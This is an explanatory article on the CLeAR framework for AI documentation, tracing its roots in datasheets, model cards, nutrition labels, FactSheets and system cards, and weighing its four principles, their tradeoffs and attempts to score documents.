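# The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency

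## Where the framework came from and what it builds on

The four principles of the CLeAR framework are that documentation for artificial intelligence (AI) should be Comparable, Legible, Actionable and Robust. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) offered these principles in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* as guidance for people who build AI and as background for people who regulate it. Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy published the report in May 2024.

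AI documentation is a written record of how people made and tested a dataset, model or AI system, what it is for, and its limitations. A dataset is a collection of examples. A model is a program that makes predictions using statistical patterns learned from such examples. An AI system is a product that contains one or more models, usually along with other software.

### Why documenting the code is not enough

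Programmers document their code mainly so that other people can use it. Documenting the code is not enough for a model, because the code can run as intended while the model performs badly. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three commercial programs that classify people by gender. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested them, the programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. The paper uses the case to show how a skew in a dataset can pass into every model trained on it, much as a faulty capacitor affects a whole circuit.

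Chmielinski and colleagues make the same argument more broadly. How well a model works depends on the quality of its training data, whom and what the data represent, and the choices its makers made in training. It also depends on how closely the actual use matches the intended one, so a system from one country or field of work may do poorly in another. Such failures can be hard to notice because models tend to "fail silently", producing normal-looking output even when given data quite unlike their training data. Someone deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to know where its training data came from, which uses its makers had in mind, and which tests they relied on before release.

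That information is quickly lost if nobody writes it down. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) describe asking developers to document their own models. One team needed several hours over two days to work out how it had transformed its training data, even though the dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns and the data scientist who had done the work was still available. The team eventually found the answer in an old programming notebook.

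*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) justified extra documents for AI partly on the ground that conventional software comes with design documents, flow charts and test plans, while AI services do not. This contrast is easy to overstate, because the research that Hind and colleagues review shows that conventional software is often poorly documented too, and that developers tend to treat documentation as a low priority. The better argument for separate AI documentation is that the data, the tests and the intended use matter more to a model's behaviour, and a manual for the code would not normally cover them.

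### The earlier formats

Four of the formats behind the CLeAR framework appeared between March and October 2018.

Datasheets came first. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for datasets. The people who make a dataset answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance, including who paid for the work and whether the people in the data consented. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions. The answers help others decide whether to use the dataset. The process is also meant to get the makers thinking, so they should read all the questions before they collect any data. Gebru and colleagues did not want the process automated because the makers would then skip that thinking.

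The Dataset Nutrition Label is shorter and more visual. Kasia Chmielinski recalled in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project* that the team was snacking and discussing internet data of unknown quality when the conversation turned to food labels. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype with seven modules, ranging from basic facts such as file format and licence to statistical plots. The label is meant for data specialists choosing a dataset, and anyone can make one, not only the dataset's owner.

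Practitioners who tried the first version said that one static label could not serve everybody, since most of them had a particular use in mind. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes the redesign, which was previewed in 2020. The reader now picks an intended use and sees the relevant warnings, each with a colour showing whether a remedy is known. For example, one warning on the label for a New York housing dataset is that some counts of rent-stabilized units are estimates, and the label explains how to find and remove them. Many of the redesigned label's background questions come from datasheets. The Data Nutrition Project, the group behind the label, built these labels itself, so it needed access to the data. In early 2023, Consumer Reports published the group's plan for a third version with a tool for making labels.

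A model card documents a trained model rather than the data behind it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that whoever releases a model attach one or two pages describing its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its test results. They intended the cards for a wide range of readers, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions. Most distinctively, they asked for separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. They explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired both women and Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men who worked in the factory. A model's average score can similarly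 hide poor results for a particular group.

IBM's FactSheets document AI services, which are functions that customers call over the internet. A speech translation service may use one model to recognize words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result, so a customer could not learn how the whole service performs from documents on each model. The supplier fills in the FactSheet, skipping or adapting questions if it chooses, for customers who are often developers without a data scientist's training. Arnold and colleagues took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's own written assurance that a product meets a standard. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues later developed a procedure for creating FactSheets and used it for nearly two dozen models (*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, 2020). *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*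 (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) describes the procedure as having seven steps, starting with finding out what the eventual readers need before anyone writes a template.

"System card" has two meanings, and the CLeAR report uses the one Meta introduced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). In this format, the company explains a whole product to its users, experts or not. The first card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta went beyond model cards because the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so users would not learn much about either from a card for the classifier. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues give the technical account in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, and by June 2023 Meta (2023) had published 22 such cards. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic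 now use the same name for the reports they publish with new models. PromptLayer's *System card*, an entry in a software vendor's glossary, lists the usual contents of these reports: test results, known failures, safeguards, and the findings of "red teams", people who try to make the model misbehave.

Datasheets and model cards have become the best known of these formats. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registries. Citations and recommendations are weak evidence that developers use the formats, however. In 2019, Hind and colleagues knew of no developers who used any of these formats regularly.

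Impact assessments differ from documentation, although the two overlap. A product team uses an impact assessment to work out what a planned system might do to individuals, communities and their surroundings, usually before development starts and mostly for its own use. Documentation covers a system's whole life, including its separate datasets and models, and often has readers outside the company. A lender planning a loan-scoring model might use an assessment to decide whether to build it. A bank that later wanted to buy the model would look in the model card for its error rates. Chmielinski and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Good documents can help assessors work faster and more accurately, and developers should update the documents with anything assessors find.

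### The 2024 report

Most of the thirteen authors had worked on one or more of these formats. The Shorenstein Center's *New Report Provides Framework for Transparency in AI Systems* introduces Chmielinski and Newman as co-founders of the Data Nutrition Project, and they worked on both versions of the label. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote the datasheets proposal. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, was the lead author on model cards, and Michael Hind of IBM Research worked on FactSheets. Emily McReynolds, an independent researcher by 2024, had co-written Meta's technical report on system cards. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Angelina McMillan-Major, also an independent researcher, had each helped write an earlier set of principles for documentation. Three more authors came from the Data Nutrition Project, and the other two were Mary L. Gray of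 Microsoft Research and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato in New Zealand.

The report is a discussion paper, which the Shorenstein Center publishes without formal review to invite feedback and debate. The views in it are the authors' own, not Harvard's or their employers'. Chmielinski and colleagues say their recommendations come from years of experience, and they include no trial of the framework itself. The report is probably best read as the considered judgement of people who have first-hand knowledge of the documentation formats and some stake in documentation being worth the effort.

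"The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" gives documentation three purposes. The first is to support responsible development and use, and limit later harm, by showing how a dataset, model or system works and what its limitations are. The second is to make its creators reflect on their choices, and the third is to make evaluation and auditing easier. The paper also argues that nobody should be allowed to create, use or sell a dataset, model or AI system without documenting it, but that documentation alone cannot ensure accountability.

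That is a firmer position than some of them had taken before. In 2018 Arnold and colleagues, including Hind, wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, partly because suppliers and customers had not yet agreed on what a FactSheet should contain. They also worried that requiring outside checks too early could hold back a young industry.

### Principles instead of another template

An appendix to the report lists sixteen documentation tools for data, models and systems. Chmielinski and colleagues decided against merging their formats into one standard form because, in their view, no single form suits every case. The right one depends on what is being documented, its likely uses and who will read about it.

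Earlier work gives this decent support. Experts in financial services told Hind and colleagues that teams there write around 100 pages on a model for regulators. But developers documenting models for a general catalogue found even a ten-question FactSheet difficult and time-consuming, and many did not know what their readers would want. The samples were small (six interviews, and nine developers at IBM), but the Data Nutrition Project had heard much the same from users of its first label.

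The authors' own formats also rest on incompatible ideas. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation, while Stoyanovich and Howe (2019), in *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models*, wanted software to generate labels automatically or semi-automatically. Adopting a common template would have meant settling that dispute. The CLeAR report leaves the trade-offs of automation open. Leaving such choices to each writer results in documents with different formats, which are harder to compare. This is one of several points where the four principles conflict.

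The principles were not entirely new either. Chmielinski and colleagues name two predecessors. One, *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), describes how McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues made templates for Hugging Face and for GEM, a benchmark for programs that generate text. They identified the groups with an interest in the documents, agreed on guiding principles, started from existing templates and revised them after feedback. The CLeAR report provides only principles and leaves others to create any templates they need.

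The framework draws more specifically on its other predecessor, Stoyanovich and Howe's 2019 paper. In a footnote, Chmielinski and colleagues match three of the framework's principles to properties that Stoyanovich and Howe listed for a good label. The definitions below come from an earlier blog post by Stoyanovich and Howe, *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*.

| CLeAR principle | Counterpart in the footnote | What Stoyanovich and Howe meant |
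|---|---|---|
| Comparable | None | – |
| Legible | Comprehensible | Short, simple and clear, not a full history of every processing step |
| Actionable | Consultative | Gives information that people can act on |
| | Concrete | Specific enough for a technical decision on whether to use the data |
| Robust | Computable | Machine-readable |
| | Composable | Can be combined with other labels when someone merges datasets |
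| | Concomitant | Stays with the dataset through each processing step |

The gap in the first row is odd because the blog post does include a property named Comparable. Under that property, labels should allow comparison between related products, which implies a standard. Perhaps the identical name seemed to need no explanation.

The match for Robust is looser than the table suggests. Stoyanovich and Howe wanted labels that software could read, merge and pass along, because they were thinking of automated pipelines, in which software reads datasets at least as often as people do. In CLeAR, Robust means that an organization keeps its documentation up to date and gives people the time and support to do so. The two ideas are related, because a label that travels with its data is easier to maintain, but a document could be Robust in CLeAR's sense without being machine-readable.

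## The four principles and the conflicts between them

### Comparable

Documentation is Comparable when a reader can compare it with the documentation of similar things. Chmielinski and colleagues want its content, its presentation and the process of writing it to follow a well-defined format. The process matters because two teams can fill in the same template and still produce records that do not match, for example if one team starts documenting at the design stage and the other after release.

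"The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" proposes a base set of facts that all documentation should cover. For every dataset, model and AI system, these include the intended use. For a dataset, they also include the source and the licence, meaning the terms on which other people may use the data. The paper gives these as examples rather than a full list.

Current practice falls well short of this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five major companies' models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and even the licence under 8. A person can often tell that two headings mean the same thing, but this is hard for software that collects facts from many cards. Some usage sections may also explain only how to run the model,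 not what it is for. Around 40% of the Hugging Face cards did not mention any unsuitable uses.

Chmielinski and colleagues expect the required facts beyond the base set to vary by field. Documentation of a speech dataset may need to give the dialect in each clip, which wouldn't apply to a set of images. Their main example compares software that looks for cancer in medical scans with software that filters spam. Missing a cancer has very serious consequences, so the main measure for the cancer software is probably sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the model finds. For the spam filter they suggest accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, because losing a legitimate email can be as bad as letting spam through.

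To see why the choice matters, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 scans show cancer and a hospital is comparing three models.

| Invented model | Cancers found (of 10) | Healthy scans wrongly flagged (of 990) | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Flags every scan | 10 | 990 | 1% | 100% |
| Working detector | 9 | 40 | 95.9% | 90% |

The model that flags nothing has the highest accuracy of the three, even though it would miss all ten patients. Sensitivity alone is no better a standard, because a model that flags every scan gets a perfect score. Documentation for cancer detectors therefore needs to include both the sensitivity and the false alarm rate.

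Accuracy works much better for spam, partly because spam is common. If 400 of 1,000 emails are spam, a filter that flags nothing is 60% accurate, while one that misses 20 spam emails and blocks 20 legitimate ones is 96% accurate. Requiring the same measure for both products would mislead the readers of one of them, so comparison needs a standard for each domain. Mamirov and colleagues want 20 to 30 essential fields for all high-impact models, including the exact names of the main tests. That would standardize the headings, but someone who knows the domain would still have to choose the measures.

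### Legible

Documentation is Legible when its intended audience can read and understand it. A page that is clear to one audience may be unclear to another, so Chmielinski and colleagues suggest different versions for different audiences. They also want someone to check that the documentation helps readers do what they are trying to do.

Legible documentation has to be candid as well as clear. Writers should state gaps in their knowledge, uncertainties, unfinished work and areas that need improvement, and they should tell readers to expect updates. However, this duty covers only what the developers consider important for the intended use, which is a large exception because developers have the most to gain from deciding that a weakness is unimportant. "The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" seems to recognize this problem, since one of its open questions is how to get companies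 to document shortcomings when doing so carries financial or legal risks.

Writers often fail to follow this principle even when they know who the reader is. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) asked 19 people who had recently built a model to write one section of its documentation. Their reader was Carmen, a fictional character with six months' experience in data science and none with neural networks. One participant, writing about the performance of a blackjack-playing model, listed technical terms from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and gave no score. A reviewer who knew reinforcement learning well thought Carmen would have a very hard time with the section.

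Some participants first answered questions about what Carmen would look for and which terms she would not know. Their sections scored no better than those of participants who had no help. With only six or seven writers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the Legible principle works largely by reminding writers to think of their audience, and that may not be enough to improve their writing.

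### Actionable

Documentation is Actionable when its intended audience can use it to make a decision. That requires the right amount of detail, which depends on who is deciding. Chmielinski and colleagues give the examples of a data scientist, who may need performance figures, a compliance officer, who may want the licence and the origin of the data, and someone affected by the system's decisions, who may mainly care whether it is biased. They suggest putting a quick summary first and the details underneath, so that each reader can find what they need.

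A document can be Legible without being Actionable. The sentence "this model may reflect biases in its training data" is easy to understand, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to use the model because it omits which groups the model treats worse and by how much. This failure seems common. Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic in the 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety testing and about 60% covered bias, but often only superficially.

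### Robust

Documentation is Robust when it is up to date and the organization can keep it that way. Chmielinski and colleagues want the people in charge of documentation to plan for updates from the start, use a format that allows additions and changes, and make writing it part of normal development work. In an Open Source Initiative webinar in October 2025, Chmielinski added that even perfect documentation is not Robust if it is hard to update.

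Suppose the developer of the working detector in the table retrains it on scans from a new machine, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. If nobody updates the model card, it will still be clear and easy to compare with others, but a hospital that relies on it will expect the detector to miss one cancer in ten when it actually misses two. According to Mamirov and colleagues, major changes to models rarely lead to updated documentation, and version records are often patchy or missing. They give no figures and studied documents at only one point in time, so this is more an impression than a finding.

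Robustness is also the hardest principle to judge from the document itself. A reader can check for a date, a version number and a contact address, but these don't show whether anyone will keep the document up to date.

### The seven tradeoffs

Chmielinski and colleagues accept that the principles conflict, and they describe seven tradeoffs. The table gives their advice on each and the main question that remains.

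| Tradeoff | Advice | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable against customized | Follow a common structure where possible, even if some information drops out | Which information can go |
| Comparable against existing tools and processes | Fit the documentation into what the organization already uses | How much teams' formats may then differ |
| Comparable against the needs of diverse audiences | Consider custom documents for some readers | When they are worth the loss of comparison |
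| Legible against too much or too little detail | Write several versions and say who each is for | How much detail each version needs |
| Actionable and Legible against comprehensive | Include what the audience needs, but be concise | What the audience needs |
| Actionable against privacy, security and trade secrets | Let developers redact sensitive information | What regulators will let them redact |
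| Robust against cost | Use a standard method to set priorities across old, current and future systems | How documentation ranks against other work |

An appendix illustrates some of these conflicts with existing formats. Dataset Nutrition Labels use the same questions for every dataset, which makes comparison easy, but some of the answers are irrelevant to some datasets. People also have to make the labels by hand, so the format does not suit data that changes quickly. FactSheets are more adaptable, so they can fit each product better, but they may not match each other.

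That contrast depends partly on how people use the formats. Piorkowski and colleagues worked with six published FactSheets for products as different as a breast-cancer detector and a weather forecaster, and could compare them section by section because all six had the same sections. A customizable format can still be Comparable if someone fixes the questions in advance. A sensible compromise would be to keep the base facts the same in every document and customize the rest. The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency does not state this as a rule, but the compromise fits its proposal.

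The appendix uses Meta's system cards and datasheets to show the tension between legibility and completeness. Meta's cards are easy for the public to follow because they omit the models' architecture, the training steps and the choice of input data. A full datasheet has enough information for technical experts but is too long and detailed for most other people. Each format can satisfy the Legible principle for its own audience, but it is difficult for one document to serve several audiences. Chmielinski and colleagues count policymakers among the likely readers of Meta's cards, and a policymaker investigating how the Instagram feed treats harmful posts would probably need some of the details they omit.

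Writing two versions would help, but the company would then have to keep both up to date. Chmielinski similarly said in the 2025 webinar that extreme legibility can reduce robustness if it uses up the available resources. The seven tradeoffs do not directly include this one.

### Privacy and redaction

The privacy example is a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people, with cases going back to 1900. The Sovereign Bodies Institute's *About the Data* lists the kinds of information the database holds, including the victim's name, age and tribal affiliation, the perpetrator's relationship to the victim, and whether there was a conviction. The institute does not publish the records, and its *Request Data* asks applicants who they are and how they plan to use the data. Staff process requests twice a year and refuse anyone who has not shown they can care for the data in a way consistent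 with Indigenous values.

Chmielinski and colleagues describe this as putting privacy ahead of being Actionable. The public list still helps a researcher studying deaths in custody decide whether to apply, because it shows that the database covers such deaths. It does not help anyone judge how complete the records are.

For documentation in general, the authors want standards to let developers redact several kinds of information:

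- personal information
- trade secrets and other protected intellectual property
- essential information or design details whose release would make the organization less competitive
- anything that could lead to security breaches, misuse or fraud

The allowance for competitiveness is very broad. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed disclosure can expose a developer's advantages in training methods, data sources or model design. But the source of a dataset is one of the few facts that Chmielinski and colleagues place in the base set, so a company could follow their advice on redaction and withhold something they think all dataset documentation should contain. They leave regulators to decide what developers may withhold, and they do not say whether developers should mark redactions. If redactions are unmarked, a reader cannot tell whether a company withheld a test's results or never ran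 the test.

One partial solution is to keep complete documentation inside the company. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Summary of the CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024), documentation provides transparency even if the organization doesn't share it externally. That may be true for the company's staff, and for auditors if they get access, but it doesn't help a customer choosing between two products.

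### The cost of the most useful sections

Chmielinski and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between robustness and resources with model cards on Hugging Face. They report that the company's research found the sections on bias, risks and limitations to be the most useful and the hardest to write. If so, developers who are short of time will tend to skimp on the most useful sections.

The research only partly supports this. Hugging Face's *User Studies* surveyed eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. They ranked bias, risks and limitations second among the sections they would look at first, but this doesn't show how useful they found the section. Their ranking was also close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, which may have influenced it. When asked what they needed to know about a model, three people mentioned its task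 or field, two mentioned the training data and two wanted instructions for use. Bias and limitations also came up, but were not the most common answer. The claim that these sections are hard to write has better support because the survey asked about that directly, though it asked the same eight people.

Hugging Face responded by offering suggested text for these sections, drawn from the cards of popular models of the same type. The company reports that this increased the number of model cards. The suggested text could also make the cards less Actionable, because developers who leave it unchanged give readers no information specific to their own model.

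### Whether the principles can settle a disagreement

The framework does not specify which principle should take priority when two conflict. Chmielinski and colleagues describe the framework as a shared vocabulary for discussion, and the first open question they list is how to balance Comparable with Actionable.

There is a reasonable case for having no fixed order of priority. Privacy should probably come before usefulness for the database of missing and murdered people, while a hospital's need to know a cancer detector's error rates should probably come before the vendor's wish to keep them secret. A rule that always favoured disclosure or always favoured secrecy would get one of these cases wrong.

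The drawback is that a developer can defend almost any omission. A company that left its cancer detector's sensitivity off the model card could draw on the framework to argue that the figure would confuse patients, that rivals' model cards omit it, or that publishing it would hurt sales. The base set would not prevent this, because test results are not among the facts the paper lists for it.

Two careful readers could also reach opposite verdicts on the same document. The definitions of Legible and Actionable both depend on the intended audience, which the writer usually chooses. But in explaining Legible, Chmielinski and colleagues say documentation should serve the people affected by a system as well as those who use or examine it. A reader applying the definition could approve a card written for radiologists, while a reader applying the explanation could reject it because patients would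 not understand it. "The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" is also inconsistent about length. It asks for "comprehensive" information under Legible, then treats comprehensiveness as competing with legibility.

Experiments with more detailed criteria suggest that such disagreements would be common. Piorkowski and colleagues had 35 data scientists rate sections of the six FactSheets on nine qualities, such as completeness, clarity and supporting evidence. All six people who rated the section on an object detector's training data thought well of it. But the three who rated the section on when the breast-cancer detector performs poorly, arguably the one a hospital would most need, disagreed widely. A split among three people is weak evidence on its own, but the study of documentation written for Carmen also found disagreement. Agreement between pairs of its three reviewers was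 only 69% to 76%, even though all three were experienced, had a half-hour briefing and had the same reader in mind.

Reviewers can do better with a detailed rubric. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024) presents one with 19 elements, each of which has a minimum standard and a standard of excellence. The researchers tried it on 25 datasets, revising the criteria as they went, and disagreements fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last. Most of the drop came in the last round, when the reviewers also discussed their differences and changed some scores, so the clearer criteria probably explain only part of the improvement.

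In a follow-up, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) applied a revised version to 30 more datasets. The median agreement was 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is random. This is high, but the reviewers had training, a manual with sample evaluations and, as before, a discussion of their differences. Someone judging a document by CLeAR's four definitions alone has none of these, and would first have to decide who the document is for and what it must contain.

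## Writing and judging a document with the framework

Chmielinski and colleagues end their report with five pieces of advice: look at past work on documentation, be realistic, start early and revise often, consider the audience, and document regardless of size. A team can follow these as steps if it considers the audience first, because it can't choose a suitable format until it knows who will read the document.

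1. Decide who will read the document and what they have to decide. The developer of a cancer detector might be writing for a hospital's buyers, its radiologists or its patients, who need different facts. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a test from financial reporting: information matters if leaving it out could reasonably change the reader's decision. By that test, hospital buyers need the detector's sensitivity but probably not a list of its software libraries. If several groups matter, the team can write separate documents or put a plain summary above the technical detail. This step has gone wrong if readers finish the document without knowing what the model is for. That happened to many non-technical practitioners in one study that Winecoff and Bogen (2024) discuss in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, a literature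 review from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

2. Choose an existing format and adapt it. This saves the team from inventing its own questions and gives readers something to compare. Chmielinski and colleagues recommend copying good habits as well as headings, including consistent wording, rules for updates, and a list of the document's authors so that readers can see whose expertise went into it. A poor choice of format shows up as many irrelevant questions, or as writers adding sections of their own. In another study in Winecoff and Bogen's review, practitioners added technical details to a standard form even though the researchers had told them not to.

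3. Match the effort to the resources and the risk. The team should consider its own size and experience, the harm the system could do, and how many other systems need documents. An old system containing many models can be extremely hard to document. Even simple cases take time: Winecoff and Bogen cite two to three hours to complete one detailed form for a dataset, not counting the time to gather the information. At three hours each, 500 datasets would take 1,500 hours, so a large organization has to start with the riskiest. Blank answers and text copied from another system's document are signs that the team has taken on too much.

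4. Start during development and revise at each technical milestone, such as the end of training or a new round of tests. Problems are cheaper to fix early, and people forget details that they don't write down. The reasons for decisions are especially hard to recover, because nobody can work them out by inspecting the finished system. The warning sign is a document that records what the team did but not why. For example, it might mention that the team removed some scans from the training data when nobody remembers the reason.

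5. Document small systems too. Chmielinski and colleagues include simple models, small datasets and even systems that follow hand-written rules, because all of these can be biased and cause serious harm. The choice here is how short a document can be. A sensible minimum would be the intended use, the source of any data, the known limits and a person to contact, with longer documents for riskier systems. This step has failed if someone complains about a system and nobody can find out who built it or what it was for.

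The last step is in tension with the third. Winecoff and Bogen warn that an organization that spreads its effort evenly over hundreds of systems may neglect the dangerous ones. An organization could follow both pieces of advice by writing a short record for every system and a full document for high-risk ones, although Chmielinski and colleagues do not propose this.

### Three documents judged by the four principles

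In the 2025 webinar, Chmielinski showed how to judge finished documents. The webinar took place on 2 October, according to the schedule in the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2025). The table summarizes Chmielinski's verdicts on three documents.

| Principle | Hugging Face data card | Google Gemini model card | Dataset Nutrition Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Standard format across the platform, but voluntary | Standard across Google's models, but the PDF format limits comparison | Standard visual structure, but may lose facts specific to a field |
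| Legible | Limited information, for technical readers | Suits ethics and safety specialists | Accessible to general practitioners and researchers |
| Actionable | Gives the licence and citation, but no guidance on use | Helps people plan safety tests, but of limited use to practitioners | Gives clear guidance on uses and limits |
| Robust | Attached to the dataset, but has no update date or contact | Has dates and a contact, but each update needs a new PDF | Has dates and a contact, but is not attached to the dataset |

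The exercise reveals specific, fixable faults, such as the missing contact on the data card. But Chmielinski applied no scoring rule, and the standard seems to shift between rows. The Gemini card does well on Legible because it suits safety specialists, but loses credit on Actionable because it offers little to practitioners. Both principles depend on the intended audience, so a judge who assumed an audience of safety specialists for both could have passed the card on both. In two of the verdicts under Robust, Chmielinski considers whether the document is attached to its dataset, which was one of Stoyanovich and Howe's properties but is not part of CLeAR's definition.

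Chmielinski is also executive director of the Data Nutrition Project, which makes the third document, the label. The label arguably does best of the three, although Chmielinski pointed out weaknesses in it. The case studies usefully demonstrate the method, but they are weak evidence that the label is better than the other two formats.

### Scoring many documents at once

Mamirov and colleagues tried a much more mechanical approach in their December 2025 *AI Transparency Atlas*. They counted section names and also built software to score 50 models. For each topic, the software searches the web for public documentation, and three language models independently label the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent. The majority label determines the score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

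The scheme has 100 points:

| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety tests, such as for deception or made-up facts | 25 |
| Critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 |
| Risk mitigation | 4 |

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour was the largest gap. It is worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it, and they lost 148. They also lost 124 points on made-up facts and 116 on child safety, each out of the same maximum.

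These results depend heavily on the choice of topics. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, rated 13 AI companies on 100 indicators in the same month and gave xAI only 14 points. Anthropic was in a middle group that averaged 36. The Index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire their data and 9 on computing power, and also covers how people use the models. Mamirov and colleagues give hardware, software and energy 5 points in total and usage statistics none. The model versions may explain part of the gap, because the Index scored Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of Grok 4.1. Both scores can still be reasonable. A safety researcher would probably learn more from the Atlas, and someone investigating the origin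 of the training data would learn more from the Index.

Using one set of weights for every model also causes the problem that CLeAR's domain-specific standards are supposed to avoid. The Atlas's published weights assign 37 of the 100 points to topics such as biological weapons, flattery of users and jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards). Most of these are irrelevant to a cancer detector, but graders cannot mark them "not applicable". A developer could document everything a hospital needs and still score no more than 63%.

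Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might write to score well. They expect that requiring detailed answers will limit this, but a detailed answer can still be false or out of date. They also report no comparison of the language models' labels with human graders' labels. The 100 Hugging Face cards they sampled may be unusually good. More than 90% of those cards covered evaluation metrics, while Winecoff and Bogen cite research that found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of model cards, though the two figures may count slightly different things.

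### A test for sufficiency

CLeAR has no rule for deciding when a document contains enough. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, proposed one in October 2025. They break a model's documentation into 217 separate facts, which they call parameters, and sort these into eight modules such as data, training and feedback. They studied 240 popular projects and gave each parameter a weight equal to the share of projects that document it:

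$$s_i = \frac{f_i}{N}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of projects that document parameter $i$, and $N$ is 240. If 60 projects state a certain fact, its weight is 0.25. A module passes when the weights of its documented parameters add up to at least:

$$\text{pass mark} = S \times \frac{o + a}{2}$$

$S$ is the total weight of the module's parameters, $o$ is the module's share of what the projects document, and $a$ is its share of the 217 parameters. In Yang and colleagues' example, $S$ is 2.4, $o$ is 0.18 and $a$ is 0.14, so the pass mark is 0.384. A project whose documented parameters total 0.26 fails. If it documents two more, worth 0.08 and 0.06, it reaches 0.40 and passes.

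The project passes with only a sixth of the module's total weight, which is a low bar. The example is fairly typical. Each kind of share should add up to 1 across the eight modules, so the average module needs only about an eighth of its weight to pass.

A bigger problem is that the weights reflect what developers already document. Yang and colleagues say that a weight does not measure importance, yet they advise teams to fill in the heaviest parameters first. When they checked 80 other projects, they found the poorest coverage in feedback, which includes how to report errors, and in wider social risks. These parameters get low weights because few projects document them. A team following the advice would therefore leave them until last, which could preserve the gaps the scheme was meant to expose.

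In a pilot with 23 developers and researchers, more than 90% of the answers favoured the format over the original documentation, both for quick understanding and for later reference. Converting existing documents to the format cut their prose by about 38%. However, all participants saw the examples in the same order, and the pilot measured their preferences rather than whether they chose better models.

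Scoring has clear advantages over four broad principles because it makes gaps visible, lets a company track its progress and probably makes reviewers more consistent. But a high total can hide the absence of a fact that a particular reader needs to make a decision. Reviewers could avoid this by listing the essential facts before they open the document and failing it if any are missing, regardless of its total score. For a hospital buying a cancer detector, the list might include the sensitivity, the false alarm rate, the types of scanner in the training data and the date of the last test.

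### Why documentation fails

Procedures and scores only help if people have the time and the incentive to write good documents. Winecoff and Bogen analyzed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 publications with empirical findings, and they identified four obstacles in organizations:

- weak incentives and too few resources
- poor communication between the teams that write documents and those that use them
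- limited awareness of ethical problems and little power to act on them
- documentation tools that don't fit into people's normal work

"The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency" reviews studies that suggest practitioners think documentation counts less toward promotion than product work. Documentation also often benefits people other than those who write it. Practitioners who had to use a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical concerns. Even good documentation had limited effects. In one study, practitioners with access to a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but like those without it, they struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

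The second review, *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, February 2026), focuses on the people who design the tools. It covers 59 publications on dataset documentation, 51 of which proposed a tool or framework, and identifies four recurring faults. Designers disagree about how documentation is supposed to help, make tools that are too detached from users' circumstances, rarely discuss the work their tools create, and leave it to others to fit the tools into an organization. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users or other affected groups in the design, and only two described building those groups' views into the tool.

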